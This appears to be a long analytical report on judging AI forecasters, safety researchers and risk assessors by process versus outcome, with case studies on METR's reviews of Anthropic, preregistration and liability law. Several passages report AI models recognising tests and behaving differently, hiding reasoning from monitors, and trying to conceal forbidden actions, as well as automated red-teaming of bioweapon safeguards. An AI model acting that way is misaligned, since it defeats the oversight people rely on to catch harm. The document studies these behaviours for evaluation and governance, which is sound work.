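|---|---|
| **Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment** | July or September 2027 |
| **Extend self-reports of how much AI speeds up work** | Mid-2028 |
| **Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of research tasks** | Late 2027 |
| **Extend the speed-up gained per point on an index of AI capabilities** | July or December 2027 |
| **Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate** | February 2027 |

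A process evaluator could already credit the authors for identifying METR's estimate as their main reason, publishing methods that gave different dates, and reporting that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large. The evaluator could also credit their warning that they had published quickly and might have made errors. The group's earlier revisions suggest that it doesn't respond only to evidence of fast progress. Its forecasts moved later during 2025, then about a year and a half earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

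The evaluator could also question the size of the revision. When something a model gave a 4% chance is reported to have happened, either the model or the report may be wrong. Someone who fully believed the 4% would need evidence 96 times as likely with a real speed-up as without one to become 80% confident that it was real. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 doesn't seem that decisive. The authors may have a good answer, since people who doubt their own model need much less evidence to abandon it. They were still investigating why the model had been wrong and had not reached strong conclusions.

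The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Several methods depend on METR's estimate, on figures from Anthropic or on people's own reports of how much AI helps them, so one error could affect several dates. Outsiders can't rule out such an error from METR's published report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other people's revised forecasts add little support. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their forecasts in response to the same report, while many others remained skeptical. A process evaluator can therefore find the reasoning open and mostly sensible but can't conclude that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027.

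An outcome evaluator has less evidence. If METR's estimate is right, the August model did badly on this question, with a Brier score of at least 1.84 out of 2. But that is only one question, and METR's estimate is uncertain. "AI 2027" looks better than it did in February, because a speed-up of 1.7 times would be five months ahead of the scenario. On the broader set of measures, though, progress was behind the scenario. The November forecast has no score yet, so an outcome evaluator can't say whether the revision was an improvement or an overreaction.

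The forecasts may still be hard to judge at the end of 2027. If AI has not outperformed top experts by then, an author who gave it a 35% chance of doing so would score 0.25 and one who gave it 65% would score 0.85, but a single result is weak evidence about which of them forecasts better. The authors also call for a pause in AI development, and a pause would mean that the condition for their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher was not met. That milestone is also defined by what a company would prefer, which outsiders may be unable to determine.

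The authors could publish predictions now, with probabilities and a scoring formula, for figures that METR or Anthropic may release in the coming months. An outcome evaluator could then begin to judge the revision well before the main forecast comes due. Each trend in the table already implies a value for mid-2027 that the authors could use, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI will be doing by then.

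## How should AI safety researchers be judged when results are slow or hard to read?

Evaluators can judge much AI safety research by its question and method before any results arrive, and later by results they agreed in advance to count. When psychology journals accept studies before seeing the results, they publish far more negative findings, apparently without a loss of quality. Evidence from biology suggests that researchers make more important discoveries when funders wait longer to judge their results. This evidence comes from other fields, and results in AI safety research can be harder to recognize.

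### What counts as a result?

AI safety research is meant to reduce the harm AI systems do, but the reduction may take years to show. A success can also go unnoticed, because nobody sees an accident that didn't happen. Even a visible success usually has several causes. Suppose an AI agent starts copying a company's private data and someone stops it in time. Stopping it took a researcher's method for detecting such behavior, an engineer's alert system and a manager who acted on the alert. The data would have leaked if any one of the three had been missing, so an evaluator who asks what would have happened without each person gives all three full credit for the same success.

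Evaluators therefore rely on substitutes such as papers, citations and benchmark scores. Counting papers rewards researchers for splitting one finding into two. Citations take years to accumulate and partly reflect how fashionable a topic is. Benchmark scores are available quickly but can improve for the wrong reason. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses an example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In one set of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. A safety team judged only on the first score would have had no reason to run the second test.

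### Accepting a study before anyone knows the result

Most journals decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results, which is a form of outcome accountability. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results get published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. At those rates, if a drug had positive results in 50 of 100 trials, readers would see 49 positive trials and 24 negative ones, and the drug would seem to have worked in about two thirds of its trials.

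Registered Reports replace this with process accountability. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can still add unplanned analyses to the final paper. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it. The parapsychologist Martin Johnson had started a similar scheme in the mid-1970s, according to *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019).

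In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 standard papers to see whether the results supported the first hypothesis in each. Schäfer and Schwarz, and later Toth and colleagues, made broader comparisons that included ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publicly record a plan but no journal promises to publish the study. *Preregistration in practice* summarizes the three comparisons.

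| Comparison | Positive results with a plan registered in advance | Positive results without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Scheel and colleagues (Registered Reports only)** | 44% | 96% |
| **Toth and colleagues** | 48% | 66% |
| **Schäfer and Schwarz** | 64% | 79% |

A positive-result rate of 96% is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists test. Suppose half of their hypotheses are true, and their studies detect 80% of true effects and wrongly confirm 5% of false hypotheses. Then 42.5% of studies would have positive results, close to the rate for Registered Reports. Even if every hypothesis were true, the rate would be 80%.

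The difference may partly reflect which studies researchers submit as Registered Reports. Guaranteed publication is most valuable to people who expect a negative result, such as those repeating an experiment they doubt. In Scheel and colleagues' sample, 41 of the 71 Registered Reports were replications, but these explain little of the difference, because only half of the 30 original studies had positive results. Researchers may still have chosen the format for their riskier original hypotheses.

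More negative results would be no improvement if they came from badly designed studies. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to compare the quality of 29 Registered Reports with that of 57 standard papers on similar topics. The raters judged eight criteria before learning the results, seven afterwards, and four after finishing the paper, according to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*. They rated the Registered Reports as much more rigorous and better overall, and about as novel and creative as the standard papers. This is some evidence that reviewing plans in advance does not favor dull research.

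Selection is a problem here too, because careful researchers may be more likely to choose Registered Reports. To reduce it, Soderberg and colleagues matched half the pairs by author or journal. But the same author may save a stronger design for a Registered Report, and raters who recognized the format may have expected it to be better. The ratings are also opinions about quality, and in the forecasting tournament, peers' ratings of written comments correlated only modestly with accuracy.

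A study can use a sound method to answer an unimportant question. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that psychology could fill its journals with findings that all replicate and still not build up knowledge, because nobody would be combining the results to solve a problem. An AI safety funder could similarly end up paying for a series of careful studies of a behavior that no dangerous system would show. Reviewers of a research plan therefore need to ask what anyone would do differently after each possible result.

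### Preregistration in AI research

AI researchers can adopt parts of this system without waiting for journals. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI venues don't require preregistration and argues that they should, although researchers in other fields report that it adds stress and lengthens projects. In 2020, a workshop at the NeurIPS conference reviewed plans before results existed.

The case for preregistration is especially strong in experiments on how AI models behave, because repeating one with different settings can take seconds and cost pennies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull estimates toward it. The tests covered 2,430 combinations of model, instructions, question and other choices, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the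 opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and present this as a robust finding.

The same freedom could produce alarming or reassuring results about safety. Suppose pressure doesn't make a model more deceptive, but a researcher tries 20 independent versions of a test for that effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 64%. If there is exactly one, an evaluator who reads only about that version can't tell that the other 19 found no effect.

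Vaccaro's template requires researchers to record the exact model versions, the full prompts, the main measure and the rule for interpreting it. They must also disclose earlier trials, such as 15 versions of a prompt they tried before choosing one. Trying several versions is legitimate, but the evaluator needs to know about it because the researcher may have kept the one that gave the expected answer.

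Registering a plan can become a formality. Toth and colleagues found that 72% of preregistered studies explained their sample size, compared with 29% of others, but studies with an explanation did not have larger samples. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) is an example from AI. The project tested ways of shrinking language models and reported a negative result. It included a program meant to enforce part of the plan automatically, but none of the project's settings activated it, and the paper reports no evidence that it ever ran. An evaluator would have been wrong to credit the project for having the program, though the paper deserves credit for disclosing the failure.

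### Giving researchers time to fail

Registered Reports work best when researchers know what they want to test. A researcher looking for a new approach may need a year to find out whether it is worth testing, so when evaluators judge the work matters as well as what they judge.

Suppose a researcher completes one project a year and can use either a familiar method or a new one. The familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30% chance of being excellent, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it succeeds 10% of the time. Its chance of success in the first year is therefore 34%. A researcher who will lose their funding after one failed project is therefore better off using the familiar method.

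But trying the new method also provides information. If it succeeds in the first year, the researcher can keep using it, with a 74% chance of success each year. If it fails, the researcher can return to the familiar method. Over five years, this strategy produces 2.66 successes on average, compared with 2.5 from always using the familiar method. Over three years, the two strategies do equally well. A funder who wants new methods should therefore forgive early failures and judge the results later.

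*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for this effect among American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds scientists for renewable five-year terms, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles, specify what the scientist will deliver, and are harder to renew after a failure.

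HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison with other scientists would mostly show that they were already outstanding. The researchers therefore compared them with NIH-funded scientists who worked in similar fields and had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of HHMI appointees, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

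HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret the flops as a sign that HHMI scientists took more risks, since scientists chosen for their promise should have had fewer. But flops grew about as much as total output, so the share of papers that flopped barely changed. The increase in top-cited papers is better evidence of risk-taking, because it was much larger than the increase in output.

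Matching can't account for everything HHMI's selectors saw in an interview. The scientists they chose also received more money and prestige, either of which could have increased citations. The study is therefore clearer evidence for combining generous funding with patience than for patience alone. It also isn't evidence for process accountability over outcome accountability, because HHMI eventually judges scientists on their results.

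Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, explained in *Hits-based Giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) that it was willing to support work with more than a 90% chance of failing if a success would be valuable enough. This makes individual researchers hard to judge by their results. Someone with a 10% chance of a major success on each project has a 59% chance of having none in five projects, and someone with a 20% chance on each still has a 33% chance of having none.

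A funder can learn faster by forecasting smaller results. Open Philanthropy's staff recorded probabilities for events such as a grantee reaching a certain milestone. In *How accurate are our predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reported on more than 700 of these forecasts that had come due. They were fairly well calibrated but not much more accurate than giving every event a 50% chance. They covered many causes besides AI, and reaching a milestone doesn't make a project useful. Such forecasts still let a funder check whether its staff understand the projects they support, long before anyone knows which projects mattered.

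### Do puzzles tell us how to judge research?

Having to justify a method might also interfere with finding a new idea. Sluga studied this with insight problems, where the obvious approach is wrong and the solver has to see the problem differently. For example, changing the numbers doesn't help solve the matchstick equation III = III + III. The solver has to turn the upright match in the plus sign sideways, which gives III = III = III.

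Process accountability seems to encourage deliberate reasoning, which might keep people working within a mistaken view of the problem. Sluga therefore predicted that people accountable for outcomes would do better on these puzzles. Three earlier studies by Eskenazi gave this idea some support. People who had to justify their process did worse than people who weren't held accountable at finding a word that connects three others, as "cheese" connects "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake".

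In Sluga's first experiment, the process-accountable group solved slightly fewer of the 12 matchstick puzzles than the outcome-accountable, hybrid and unaccountable groups, but the difference was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Process-accountable participants also gave up early more often. Their bonus depended only on how well they described their strategy, so they lost no money by abandoning a hard puzzle. Their lower scores may reflect this incentive more than any effect of process accountability on their thinking.

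The experiments' combined results were mixed. Sluga found preliminary evidence for the prediction in the word puzzles but concluded that the theory behind it was inadequate. Evidence on more open-ended creativity is also mixed. Häusser and colleagues found similar average creativity under process and outcome accountability, though people who weren't held accountable produced more unique ideas.

Even a clear result from the puzzle studies would apply to only part of research. A puzzle has one correct answer, which solvers usually recognize when they find it, whereas safety researchers choose their own questions, work on them for months, and can reach an answer that seems right but isn't. Solving a puzzle may resemble having an idea, but most research consists of checking whether the idea is true, and deliberate reasoning helps with that. A sensible response to the puzzle studies would be to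 require researchers to explain how they checked their ideas but leave them free to explore, though the evidence for this is weak.

### A change of direction at Anthropic

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had come to focus more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think.

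One reason Lindsey gives is that companies often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can do more without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model has proved difficult, while turning a model's internal activity into text is proving practical.

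A process evaluator could credit the team for publishing reasons that others can check. The evidence on written reasoning comes from two companies, and according to the announcement, the new tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense. The evaluator could also credit the team for changing course when progress was difficult, since the usual worry is that people will instead put more resources into a struggling project.

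The same evaluator would want to see what the team had expected from the older research, and by when. A goal as large as complete understanding can always seem to need a few more years, so a decision to leave it is easiest to assess against milestones written down earlier. Notes from the time of the decision would also be better evidence of the team's reasoning than an explanation published after a year of change.

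*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift toward problems where it could measure progress. Agreement from another team is some support, but the two decisions aren't independent, because in his talk Nanda named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

Some evidence also favors the older research. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, the small units that make up a network. If they were right, nobody could understand a network without first untangling it. Cammarata estimates that in one language model, about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main job and only 2% to 4% were still not understood. A 2023 project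 that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found fewer than 2% of neurons interpretable.

Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI startup, and published the essay in October 2026 as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people can so far explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. An evaluator can't settle the matter by comparing 90% with 0.01%, because someone could know the main job of nearly every neuron and still not know how billions of connections between them produce an answer. Cammarata also notes that the 90% depends on what counts as one job.

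A fair process evaluator wouldn't blame Anthropic's team for not considering an essay that appeared after most of the shift had happened. But the team can still decide how much of the older work to continue, so the evaluator could ask what evidence would persuade it to do more of it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion paper to the essay, tested written descriptions of neurons partly by using them to predict when the neurons would respond. Researchers can check such predictions within days, which gives them an early result when the final goal is far away, though a good score would not show that the research makes models safer.

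An outcome evaluator would start with what the newer work has produced. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favors informative descriptions. While checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used this method to find cases where the model had recognized a test without saying so. AI agents using the method also did better than agents using other methods at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately given bad behavior.

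The outcome evaluator could credit these results, especially the last one, because the researchers knew the right answer. But training rewards a description for allowing a good reconstruction, whether or not it is true, so a readable description could still be wrong. The researchers therefore confirmed their main examples with other methods. Finding a planted problem is also different from finding one that nobody knows about, and neither shows that Anthropic's released models do less harm.

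The same evaluator could fault the older research for not reaching a complete explanation. That would be premature if the newer tools depend on what the team learned from it, or if others later succeed by using it. Judging every team on results within 18 months would also discourage work that needs ten years. One option, following Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measurable and unmeasurable tasks, is to divide the work between teams. Anthropic's team could be accountable for near-term results, while groups such as Goodfire pursue fuller explanations and their funders judge them later and more on their methods.

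Under the team's own time frame, an outcome evaluator should have something to check by the middle of 2028. For example, the team could say now how many planted problems it expects its tools to find that someone reading the model's written reasoning would miss, and how many false alarms it would accept. Anthropic has done something similar with another safety goal. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in February 2026 it set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027, expressed "moderate confidence" of success, and described how it would make the comparison.

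In October, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September. Setting the test in advance made it harder to redefine success afterwards. But the company had planned to judge for itself whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves room for interpretation. The phrase "moderate confidence" is also too vague to score. An outside judge would fix the first problem and a stated probability would fix the second. The interpretability team could use both measures too.

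## How should people who assess the risks of AI systems be judged?

Evaluators can judge people who assess catastrophic risks by counting smaller, more frequent failures and examining how the assessors reached their conclusions. They can't just wait for catastrophes, because they may learn little even from decades without one. Outside reviewers at AI companies have already found weak arguments and imprecise wording by examining assessors' reasoning. But the companies largely decide what these reviewers can see and publish, so the public has to trust much of the result without being able to check it.

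### Why quiet years prove so little

Suppose two people assess the chance that AI will cause a major disaster in any given year. One says 1% and the other says 10%. Ten years then pass without a disaster. If each year's luck is independent, the chance of ten quiet years is 90% if the first assessor is right and 35% if the second is. The ratio between them measures how strongly the record supports the first:

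0.99¹⁰ / 0.90¹⁰ = 0.904 / 0.349 ≈ 2.6

An evaluator who had thought the two assessors equally credible should now put the chance that the first is right at 72%, which is a small shift for a decade of evidence. A disaster in the tenth year would have made the odds about 4 to 1 in favor of the assessor who said 10%.

The smaller the risks, the longer it takes to tell them apart.

| Yearly risks compared | Odds for the lower one after ten quiet years | Quiet years needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
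|---|---|---|
| **10% and 50%** | 357 to 1 | 6 |
| **1% and 10%** | 2.6 to 1 | 32 |
| **0.1% and 1%** | 1.1 to 1 | About 330 |

These figures are calculated as if every year were the same. An AI system from 2036 will differ from one released in 2026, so a decade without incident is even weaker evidence about the next system.

The Brier score also gives assessors little reason to take small risks seriously. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q raises their expected penalty by 2(p − q)². Reporting 50% when they believe 75% adds 0.125, while reporting zero when they believe 1% adds only 0.0002. Under a logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, an assessor who reported zero would receive an infinite penalty if the disaster happened. That is a better incentive, but it still takes a disaster to show who was wrong.

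Evaluators can learn faster by dividing a disaster into steps. Suppose an assessor thinks that a company's safety filters will fail twice a year and that each failure has a 0.5% chance of leading to a disaster, so the yearly risk is about 1%. If the filters fail eight times in the first year, the same calculation gives about 4%, and the assessor should either raise the estimate or explain why these failures were less dangerous. The evaluator has then tested the predicted failure rate within a year, although the 0.5% remains a matter of judgment.

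### Near misses can look like successes

This approach depends on people treating a failure as a failure even when it does no harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss, in which chance helped prevent a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

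This resembles outcome bias, except that people overlook a warning because of good luck rather than blame someone for bad luck. Nobody criticizes the manager who nearly lost a mission, and the organization has no reason to look for what went wrong.

In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about near misses chose riskier options than people who did not, because the risk felt lower to them. Some reduction in perceived risk can be rational. Suppose an engineer thinks a part has either a 5% or a 25% chance of failing on each flight, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 15%, and it should fall to about 14% after one safe flight. But people in the experiments seemed to feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. If the engineer also found an unexpected crack in the part after landing, the estimate should probably go up.

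An article published by AIHA, an association for workplace health and safety professionals, suggests that so few people react this way because a near miss looks much like a false alarm until something bad happens. Accountability may help. In three later experiments, messages stressing accountability, the importance of a project and aversion to risk led business students and NASA staff to examine near misses more critically.

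Anthropic disclosed what may be an example in August 2026. Its classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons, did not run on its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone who had assessed the risk assuming that the classifiers covered all chats was mistaken, even if no contractor ever asked for anything dangerous.

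*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, notes that Anthropic went back and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". A process evaluator could credit the company for treating the gap as bad news, but should also ask why nobody noticed it for eleven months and whether other ratings depend on safeguards that nobody has checked.

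### The L'Aquila trial

Even when a disaster happens, it is difficult to judge the people who assessed the risk. In early 2009, small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, alarmed residents by predicting earthquakes from radon gas, a method that seismologists don't consider reliable. On March 31, members of the government's Major Risks Commission met in the city to assess the danger. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told a television reporter that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. When the reporter asked whether people should have a glass of wine, he said yes. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people.

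Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers from the meeting with manslaughter. They accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. Prosecutors argued that some victims would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor, but stayed indoors that night because officials had reassured them. Many news reports wrongly described this as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake.

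In October 2012, a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

The charge concerned process, but prosecutors would hardly have studied the meeting if no earthquake had followed, which makes it hard to judge the assessment fairly. After the disaster, an international commission on earthquake forecasting reported to the Italian government that a series of tremors can raise the short-term chance of a large earthquake a hundredfold or more and still leave it below 1% a day. Someone who gave a 0.5% chance could therefore have been right even though the earthquake happened. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi had called a large earthquake unlikely but said nobody could rule it out.

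The statement that the tremors were a good sign would have been wrong even if no earthquake had followed. The appeals court made roughly this distinction when it judged the scientists' assessment by what was known at the time and held De Bernardinis responsible for his own reassurances. An AI company can make such judgments easier by keeping a dated record of its assessors' conclusions, with probabilities, which an evaluator can compare with what the company told the public.

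Punishing only false reassurance would also encourage false alarms, much as blaming intelligence analysts for missed threats can. If the true chance of an earthquake is 1% each time experts issue a warning, about 99 of every 100 warnings will be false, and people will stop listening. Experts may also refuse the job. Luciano Maiani, the head of the Major Risks Commission, resigned after the 2012 verdict.

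### Liability after harm and regulation before it

Societies can make companies pay for harm after it happens or regulate their conduct beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability resembles outcome accountability, because a company pays only if someone is harmed. If victims must also prove that the company was careless, liability becomes a hybrid of outcome and process accountability. Safety regulation is mostly process accountability, because a company can be penalized for breaking the rules even if nobody is hurt.

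Shavell identified four considerations. The first, which usually favors liability, is that companies know more than regulators about their own activities. A company that expects to pay for harm can choose the precautions that work best, while a regulator may require the wrong ones. Liability also tends to have lower administrative costs, because courts hear cases only when harm occurs, while regulators must check everyone.

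The other two considerations favor regulation. A company may escape a lawsuit if the harm is widely spread, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to its source. It may also cause more damage than it can pay for, which weakens its reason to be careful. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $200 million to reduce the chance of a $2 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The spending would reduce expected harm by $2 billion, but it would reduce the company's own expected losses by at most $100 million, because the company can't lose more than it is worth.

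- The expected benefit to society is 0.001 × $2 trillion = $2 billion, ten times the cost.
- The expected benefit to the company is 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million, half the cost, because it cannot lose more than it has.

A company that considered only its own money would skip the precaution, even if the courts were certain to hold it liable. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate harms, since insurers would charge careless companies more. But no insurer is likely to cover $2 trillion, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

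AI developers know far more than regulators about their systems, which favors liability, but the worst harms could exceed anything the developers can pay, which favors regulation. Shavell proposed using both, with regulation requiring a minimum of care and liability giving companies a reason to do more. He also argued that obeying the rules should not automatically protect a company from liability, because a company protected in this way would have no reason to exceed the minimum.

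Process accountability could also discourage companies from profiting by putting other people at risk, as Pitesa and Thau found it did for people investing others' money. This requires an evaluator to see how the company makes decisions before anything goes wrong.

### What outside reviewers have found at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR's reviews of parts of them show that an outsider can find faults in a risk assessment without waiting for harm. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument from February that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few participants, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also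 overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, had since indicated that the model could not do research unaided in key fields. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. Anthropic's assessors were like the loan officer who approved a restaurant without reading its accounts. An evaluator who checked only whether they were right would have missed the weak reasoning and learned nothing about whether to trust their next report.

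The next report had a different kind of problem. In the public version, from August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speed-up of more than 2 times seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

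The published sentence may have been true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have found the discrepancy.

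### What the public still can't check

METR also investigated the speed-up for itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

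Readers can examine some of the resulting evidence. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also had results from informal staff polls, which it treated as very loose evidence. Employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That doesn't mean research as a whole sped up by as much, because a person who finishes an experiment's code in an hour may still wait weeks for the computers to run it.

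The benchmark figures alone are not enough to determine whether progress has doubled or barely changed. METR's conclusion that it had roughly doubled also depended on evidence that Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other developers go faster. A table in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know where evidence is missing but can't tell whether it was convincing. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous.

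There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models for the work. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, so METR disclosed the conflict and had a colleague review that person's work. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so if he is right, they did not simply confirm their expectations.

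But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and recognizes that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR could report that the check was dropped, but not what it would have found.

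In other reviews, METR had less access and Anthropic had more control over the text. For a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It had ten business days to test the model, and Anthropic could edit the summary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

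A reviewer with complete access can find that a conclusion follows from the evidence, that the calculations are correct and that the public version matches the private one, but even these findings would not prove that the chance of a catastrophe is low. METR and Anthropic agreed that it was low. However, they looked at much of the same evidence, so they could have made the same mistake.

Outsiders could at least check the reasoning if companies agreed to publish redacted evidence after a delay. A technique that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in two years. Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment now. Legislators could then judge the evidence without giving it to competitors, provided they kept it secret and had advisers who understood it.

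### What European and American rules would require

Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily and could stop. Lawmakers have proposed or adopted rules that make parts of this process compulsory. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes the main provisions of the SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft with one Republican backer.

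| | EU code of practice | US SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Voluntary, but the AI Act's own duties are binding | None unless Congress passes it |
| **Procedures** | A written safety framework, risk assessments before release, and reports of serious incidents | Evaluations overseen by a new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| **Outside evaluators** | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
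| **Liability for results** | Not part of the code | Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The code relies mostly on process accountability. Developers of the most capable models decide in advance which risks they will accept, test each model against those limits, and send the results to the EU's AI Office. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. A developer that breaks the underlying law risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

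The code also takes some outcomes into account by requiring developers to report serious incidents within days. These reports could give evaluators the record of smaller failures they need. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so a company may not have to report a near miss. The regulator might never hear about an eleven-month gap in a safety filter if nobody exploited it. Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest the company might not learn much from it either.

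Liability in Europe comes from other laws. A revised EU directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, makes producers liable for injuries and property damage caused by defective software, including AI. It should give developers a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but for the worst disasters it has the weakness Shavell described.

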